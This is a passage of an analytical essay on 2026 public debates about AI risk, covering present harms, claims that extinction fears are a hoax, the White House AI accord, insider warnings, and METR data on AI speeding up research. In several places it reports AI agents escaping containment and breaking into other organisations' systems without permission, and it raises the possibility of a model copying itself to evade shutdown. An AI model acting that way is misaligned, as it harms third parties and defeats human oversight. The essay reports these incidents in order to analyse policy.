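Harris's officials told reporters that she wanted people to ask who suffers the harms of AI most acutely and "who has been at the table". Crawford and Calo had described some of these harms in 2016. In one study, Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks. The news organisation ProPublica found that software widely used by American judges to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Police in Chicago used an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the list made those people more likely to be targeted by police but did not reduce crime.

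In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender extend the point to the workers AI depends on. Companies pay contractors to label disturbing material so that models will not reproduce it, and Hanna and Bender describe this labour as repetitive, often traumatic and badly paid. They also mention people who read languages other than English, in which hate speech and misinformation spread.

A catastrophe could also harm people unequally, so unequal harm does not by itself show that present harms should come first. A pandemic or an attack on hospitals would probably kill more poor people than rich ones, and extinction would kill everyone. The argument also needs the political premise that dangers to powerful people will get attention anyway, because those people have strong reasons to protect themselves. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm, by contrast, may not even learn why. If that is right, governments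 should deliberately favour people who cannot make themselves heard. The premise is plausible, but powerful people also neglect dangers to themselves, particularly when prevention is expensive and the danger seems remote.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, trace the imbalance to the way experts describe risk. They argue that people choose which risks to name, measure and address, so risk is not simply a property of a model that experts can measure. When companies and governments treat risk as a technical problem, they look for technical fixes and leave questions about rights, accountability and remedies for victims until later. This criticism would apply to a government that tested every frontier model for its ability to help make weapons but gave a man wrongly arrested because of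 software no way to challenge that software. The criticism does not imply that the tests are unnecessary.

### Talk of all-powerful AI serves the companies

The *Nature* editorial compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It said that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Bender had made the point about investment more bluntly in 2023, when she wrote that software that could take over the world "must be something amazing". She repeated the argument in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction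 and the exploitation of workers.

It is hard to tell whether fear has helped the companies. The Nation sees some logic in the theory, since investors have kept giving them enormous sums despite years of dark warnings from executives. But investors might have paid as much or more without the warnings. Meanwhile, the public has become warier. The magazine cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The theory also fits some warnings badly. For example, a researcher who resigns and accuses a former employer of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to be promoting the company.

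Timnit Gebru makes a more persuasive version of the claim about regulation. Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. In October she said that technology leaders were marketing their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Existing law makes companies liable for faulty products. Gebru thinks the companies are lobbying for self-regulation to escape that liability, and that the result is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

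The companies' proposals offer some support for this. Most of the measures in Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown were voluntary, as The Nation points out. But the warnings also led members of Congress to demand binding rules, which a company trying to escape regulation would not want.

The companies' motives don't determine whether the danger is real, even if Gebru is right about them. A tobacco company that warned about smoking in order to shape the rules would still be right that smoking causes cancer. Motives matter more when governments decide whose evidence to rely on and who should draft the law. Many people who have warned of extinction, including many of the professors who signed the 2023 statement, have no AI company to promote.

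### Work on present harms prepares for later ones

The fourth argument appeals to people who take catastrophe seriously. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, argued in the 2023 *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing the current problems with AI could help to prevent threats of extinction. Harris's officials said something similar when they called for rules and accountability "to get ahead of problems before they fester".

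Suppose a hospital has to report every serious error by its diagnostic software. The regulator learns how such systems fail, the supplier gets used to disclosing failures, and legislators learn which duties companies can evade. All of this would help if a more dangerous system came along. The habit of disclosure may matter most, because a company that has concealed small failures for years is unlikely to report a large one.

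Some measures against present harms would do more than others to prevent a future catastrophe. Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside access to models would help with nearly any risk. An audit that checks whether hiring software treats women fairly will reveal almost nothing about whether a model can help someone make a virus. Liability is of limited use because damages cannot compensate anyone for extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than a company can pay. The approach also takes time, and a regulator can learn from small failures only if they happen before a large one.

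This argument fits awkwardly with the claim that catastrophe is a fantasy, because anyone who values work on present harms partly as preparation has to believe there may be something to prepare for. It therefore supports Harris's position much better than Hanna and Bender's.

### Responses to the warnings of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 divided people who had long agreed that present harms came first. Gebru kept that view. When someone on X asked her to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she had not spent decades on research to discuss "the Cookie Monster not being real". Around the beginning of December, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that talk of autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of corporate power.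 She also objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security, because that can remove decisions about it from public debate.

Others accepted that the attack mattered but disputed the usual description of it. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, called it a chain of poor human decisions, not the escape of a rogue AI. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute likewise held companies responsible for not following standard cybersecurity practice. They have a point, because describing the attack as an AI's escape can make a negligent company look like a victim. But while careless containment explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they then broke into other people's systems.

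A third group now wants action on both present harms and future catastrophe. On 14 September Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, issued a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer wrote that nobody could trust what "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation to hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm. She called unregulated AI an existential threat "to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", using "existential" in both Harris's sense and the usual one. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* used the statement to answer Trump.

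A veteran activist wrote in Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* that many progressives ranked AI below war, climate change and authoritarianism. He once had too, but he now considered the race to build more powerful AI the most urgent threat to humanity. He argued that AI accelerates the other problems, and that the race for systems more capable than people could make every other victory impossible to sustain. The security incidents had made the danger concrete for him. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) makes the same case in very similar words, so the two articles are weak evidence of a wider movement. The Nation's impression was that a "surprisingly large subset" of progressive critics still dismissed the reports, but it gave no count.

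The activists in The Progressive want a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest frontier models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. People who think extinction is a fantasy could support that to protect local electricity and water supplies. At the People's AI Assembly in October, which the AI Now Institute co-hosted, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. Preventing extinction and protecting local supplies would still call for different rules, because a local moratorium can protect a town's water but does little about a model trained in another state.

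Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are likely to divide this alliance too. Fight for the Future wants rules that do not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. People who mainly fear biological weapons may want to restrict the most capable of these models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

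## The view that the fear of AI is itself the mistake

Sunak thought extinction by AI was unlikely, but he founded an institute in case he was wrong. Donald Trump and most of his administration deny that the danger exists. They think the emergency is that frightened voters and lawmakers might stop the United States from building AI and let China overtake it. On this view, people who warn of extinction are doing harm, and a government that listened to them would make a serious mistake.

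Both positions lead to the advice not to worry. But Sunak's reassurance depends on how good the preparations are, while Trump's depends on there being no such danger, so Trump's needs much stronger evidence about AI itself.

### Vance's speech in Paris

US Vice-President JD Vance told other leaders at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the theme of the 2023 summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He thought such conferences were often too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite attitude more clearly than any earlier technology. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

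Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that it would protect the largest companies from competition. He pointed to the European Union's privacy law, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless legal costs and led some to block European users. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

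Vance did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and he never mentioned extinction. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own. He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters".

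In 2025, the administration's official position was that something else mattered more than AI risk. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, described Vance's speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrain a technology when its dangers are uncertain. Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

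### The statements of September 2026

The tone hardened in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news. As Trump left Dallas on 10 September, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win in AI, and that he put its lead over China at about a year.

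Trump gave another reporter a different kind of answer that week, saying "It's going to be fine" and "we'll always have something to stop them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. That answer implies that AI systems might need to be stopped. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned, objected that an AI system could copy itself to other computers before anyone unplugged it.

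Also on 10 September, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a defence conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He said it came down to "fear of data centers, fear of change", all combined in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) adds that Michael had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon then declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

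Michael's explanation of why people believe the warnings may be partly right, since many people dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. But it isn't evidence about whether Coxon was correct.

Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that on 13 September, at his golf course in Ireland, Trump said "very negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", though he also said that "we could put guardrails". The same day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that "we don't need everybody to panic right now", using the same qualification, "right now", as Sunak had. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that Johnson was content for companies to slow down if they wished, but opposed an emergency moratorium by Congress.

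Trump dropped any such qualification on 14 September. In a series of posts he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and named himself "the Hoax Buster". He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, during a live interview in Los Angeles. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

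Johnson explained the word "hoax" to reporters the next day. He said the public had seen this before: somebody creates a catastrophe, the media get worked up, and everyone is told they will be dead in ten years. According to Truthout, he concluded that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

Johnson's version is easier to defend than Trump's because Johnson denies only that extinction within a decade is certain, which few people had claimed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance above 10%. Someone who puts it at 15% still expects to be alive in ten years, so Johnson's statement could be true without refuting Hubinger's estimate.

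The administration was also divided. An unnamed industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI improving itself unchecked, but that most of the administration was "accelerationist", meaning it wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

### Failed predictions of doom

Trump set out the historical argument most fully in a post on 21 September, which Townhall (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the people who once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years were now saying the same about AI. Townhall, a conservative site, said humanity would more likely adapt and prosper, as it had after every major technological leap.

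Climate change is a poor example. The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 United Nations scientific report on how far countries would have to cut emissions by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. It was not a forecast that everyone would be dead by then. Trump also wrote that the planet had been cooling, which is false.

A better example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which was badly wrong. Many people who have predicted imminent disaster were sincere and well qualified, and alarm brings attention and sometimes money. So it is sensible to ask for stronger evidence for a new prediction, especially one with a date.

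Failed predictions of disaster are weaker evidence against a later prediction when the supposed cause is new. Ehrlich was wrong largely because he underestimated how much food farmers could grow, and crop yields have no bearing on whether people could stop an AI system that resisted them. Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Few computers broke down on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing the software that would have misread the date.

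Another difficulty for the argument is that the failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weak evidence of safety. However dangerous the world had been, the record would contain only failed predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### Whether existing law is enough

In the same post, Trump promised that "we will be careful", because the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in if we have to". Fraud and hacking are crimes with or without AI, and agencies already regulate medicines, aircraft and banks. New AI laws might duplicate those rules and would soon be out of date. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson later said that much of what Congress had drafted on AI in 2024 was already obsolete (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

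Existing law is a reasonable answer to many present harms. A prosecutor does not need a new statute to charge someone who uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account. Existing law is a much worse answer to catastrophe, because prosecution comes after the damage and deters only people who expect to survive and face trial.

Criminal law is also poorly suited to loss of control, because it usually requires a person with a guilty intention. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who break into computers intentionally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was hard to say which person intended the intrusion. A civil suit for negligence might succeed, but only after the harm was done. Johnson's point about obsolescence and Sunak's reluctance to legislate count mainly against detailed technical rules.

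### Whether the companies want to shut out rivals

*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, had already argued that AI leaders expected the rules to ruin other companies. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", at the expense of start-ups. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he also called Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture".

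If a safety audit costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for it, while a start-up may have to close. Strict rules could also hold back open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Timnit Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, but she thinks they want to escape liability and should face stricter law. Sacks wants less regulation because he thinks the companies are seeking laws that only they can afford to obey.

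Careful drafting can meet part of his objection. Amodei replied in October 2025 that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption protects start-ups, but not necessarily a mid-sized rival that has just outgrown it. Vance's advice to ask who benefits from a rule is useful here. Legislators can apply it to each clause without first deciding whether AI could kill everyone.

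Sacks's charge, like Gebru's, does not settle whether the warnings are true, and people who dismiss the danger also have motives. If self-interest discredits Amodei, it also discredits Huang, who told Trump that people were too worried and who sells the chips that AI companies use. Share prices fell on the morning of 14 September on news that AI development might slow, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

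Some of the accusations went beyond self-interest. Sacks has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election season and competition from open-source models. Trump wrote that people who warned about AI would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests at heart, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

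On 28 September Johnson called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop". There is a little evidence of Chinese interference. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* reports that X had identified a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 automated accounts, but only about 200 of them had posted material that could affect the American debate over AI and energy. That is far too few to explain opposition that polls found in both parties.

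### The race with China

"Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in Ireland. At the White House on 29 September, he said there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States.

Even people who fear superintelligence have reason to take this argument seriously. If American companies stop and Chinese companies do not, the most powerful systems will still be built, but later and under an authoritarian government that may use them for surveillance and war. The United States would also have given up its influence over how anyone builds them.

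But the argument works only if the winner can control what it builds. If loss of control is a real danger, a superintelligence that nobody can direct threatens Americans wherever it is built, and there is no benefit in building it first. The race is therefore no reason to think the danger is a hoax. Speed becomes the safer choice only once someone has shown on other grounds that the danger is small.

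Trump's own estimate of the lead also weakens the case against any slowdown. If the United States is a year ahead, a pause of two or three months would shorten the lead but not end it. The estimate could be wrong, though, and companies that have stopped may find it hard to start again together.

The argument also applies mainly to a country slowing down alone. Coxon asked for international coordination because he feared a race with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that the administration had itself shown interest in negotiating limits with Beijing when Trump visited in the spring. On 14 September Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had declared that China would not obstruct AI, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi declared this. A stronger objection to an agreement than this unsourced remark is that compliance would be difficult to verify even with a willing partner, because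 a government cannot easily see what a rival is training inside a data centre.

### Researchers who doubt the extinction argument

Trump's case rests on history, law and geopolitics and has very little to do with how AI works. Some researchers have made a more technical case and reached more cautious conclusions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting society to adopt those products, and they argue that adoption is slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have further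 reasons to move slowly. If that pattern holds, people will have time to find and correct dangerous faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of loss of control distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. They reply that no sensible organisation would give such power to a system that had not worked well on smaller tasks, and that a system that misinterpreted its instructions so badly would fail those tasks first. They recommend controls that engineers already use for other dangerous machines and software, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

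In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in this argument by breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation, the stage meant to show whether a system is reliable. Slow adoption is also a weaker protection inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works. Anthropic, for example, did not have to rebuild physical facilities before its models took over most of the work in a quarter of its research tasks. The break-in, however, caused limited damage and people discovered it. This fits the prediction that failures will give warning before they become catastrophic, but one incident cannot establish whether the next failure will be as mild.

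Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening the computer systems that attackers would target, and to collect better evidence through incident reporting and transparency. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The two groups agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, and that an AI system able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is near, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development weakens the case that AI risk is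 not an emergency.

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, took the opposite approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked how powerful AI could kill everyone and left aside how soon it might come. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate.

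Human extinction proved very hard to achieve because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and an AI system would then have to find them. Extremely potent greenhouse gases might make the Earth uninhabitable, but making enough of them would take a great deal of industry. In every scenario the AI would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, deceive people or win their help, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

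The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction, but they expected such a threat to develop slowly enough that people might notice and respond. A superintelligence might find a method that no human analyst has imagined, but that objection applies equally to any analysis, so it should not count for much without some evidence. The figure of 800,000 survivors matters more for policy, because a disease that left so few people alive would be by far the worst event in human history. It might also end civilisation for good, which would make it an existential catastrophe without extinction. Doubts about extinction are therefore no reason to neglect catastrophic risk, and neither study supports the word "hoax".

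### What the administration has done

Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety when he returned to office and introduced no rules of his own for more than a year. In June 2026, after Anthropic told the administration about Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to break into secure computer systems, Trump directed officials to set up a framework for some government oversight of the public release of the most advanced models.

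The framework's details remain classified, according to the Los Angeles Times, so outsiders cannot tell which risks it covers, whether companies have to comply, or whether officials can stop a release. If it applies only to public releases, as the newspaper's description suggests, it may not reach a model that a company keeps for internal research. The Indian Express reports that the government also briefly banned one of Anthropic's models, and that Trump said he had already stopped the company from doing anything harmful, which implies he accepts that there was harm to prevent.

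On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies committed themselves to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them as well;
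- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks, along with models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted phrase describes loss of control on a small scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects it to recent incidents at three of the signatories, including four in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Trump can consistently sign the accord and deny that AI will destroy humanity, but signing it is harder to reconcile with his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

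The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Johnson, who had pushed for the meeting for weeks, also described the commitments as voluntary. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn them into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company's audit may be much stricter than another's.

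The White House added deadlines to the six companies' promises on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the auditors will start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the commitments are voluntary, with no new law to enforce them.

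## The view that the emergency has already begun

The White House accord gives AI companies until the end of December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Jacob Coxon, who worked on frontier models at OpenAI and Anthropic, fears that AI could be out of control within a year of that date. Many people who think the emergency has begun accept that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They fear that far more capable models will arrive before anyone knows how to control them, and that time to prepare is running out.

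### Warnings from inside the companies

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and that many executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press are afraid in private.

eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time. He argued that even a careful company may accept greater risks when the alternative is to fall behind its rivals. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considers the safety work at both companies real but inadequate to the pressure it is under. If he is right, replacing one chief executive with a more conscientious one would not help much, because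 the new one would face the same competitors.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, though he could still be mistaken.

Joe Benton, another researcher who resigned, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023. It described this one as different partly because Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported it.

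Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade got most of the attention, although he published no calculation behind it. In the same post, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend. Hubinger is a more reliable source on this point because he leads Anthropic's alignment research and would probably know if the company had such a plan.

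### The calls to slow down

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

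People kept signing the letter after it came out on 28 July 2026, so news reports give different numbers of signatories. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the programmer Simon Willison had reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

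The letter is evidence of wide concern inside the companies, but it does not show that more than a thousand employees think the emergency has begun. They asked for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Someone who thought the danger was ten years off could have signed it. Sam Altman, whose company helped shape the letter's wording, told reporters that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

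On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further, writing in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. "Given the urgency", they called on the companies to work together. They evidently did not think their own safety laws were enough.

Later that month Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks and admit outside testers, and would let governments block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before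 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

People who consider the matter urgent still disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants one that lasts until alignment and security are in a much better state.

### The argument

People who believe the emergency has already begun argue that AI models are becoming more capable very quickly. The models also do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, which could speed up progress further, and the methods for aligning and overseeing them are not keeping up. If this is all true, companies and governments need to build protections now, even if no existing model could cause a catastrophe.

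Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. Rapid progress would be much less worrying if oversight improved just as fast, and slow progress would leave more time to fix poor oversight.

### How quickly the models are improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR developed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve for each AI model that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance is

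1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 27 hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It may finish them much faster than that, and it also fails half of them. Reliable work is shorter: if b were 1, the same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of just under seven hours.

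In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on a new and harder set of mostly software tasks. It also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks.

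The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the time-horizon method on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was. But the problem largely disappears above 30 minutes, which the leading models passed some time ago.

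A more serious objection is that some tasks are much harder to check than others. A computer can check whether a program runs, which makes programming easy to test and to train for. It is much harder to check whether someone has chosen a good research question. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, said he was not surprised.

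Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on time horizons badly overestimate what AI can do in a real workplace, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours, whereas METR's figure for public models was as high as 27 hours.

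Naam is right about the level of ability, and anyone who reads METR's figure as the length of an ordinary research task that AI can do will be misled. But the same data show rapid growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the tasks that took two to four hours. By October, seven months later, they completed 35% of the tasks that took four to eight hours, so they did better on these than they had on tasks half as long. This is slower growth than METR's doubling time may imply, but a company whose agents can take on work twice as long every seven months still has little time to adapt its safeguards.

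### How much of the research AI is doing

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, caused more alarm that month than anything else. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

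METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If both numbers are right, the pace of progress would have risen by less than a fifth without AI's help, instead of nearly doubling. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the process.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff thought that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's overall progress had only doubled. Staff may have overestimated how much the model helped them, or their extra work may have had to wait for scarce computing power. Either explanation is a reason not to assume that AI progress will speed up as much as researchers' work does.

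The published evidence is incomplete. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take one of the report's most important findings on trust. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

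By OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The company says that people remain central to its research. But it also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it released to reach that level, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AI is clearly speeding up research at both companies, but it is still unknown whether it can do so without people choosing the direction.

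### Whether oversight is keeping up

Much of today's oversight depends on models writing out their reasoning. Most frontier models do this before answering a hard question, and a person or another AI system can read the text, known as a chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. This works only if a model needs to write down its reasoning and does so honestly.

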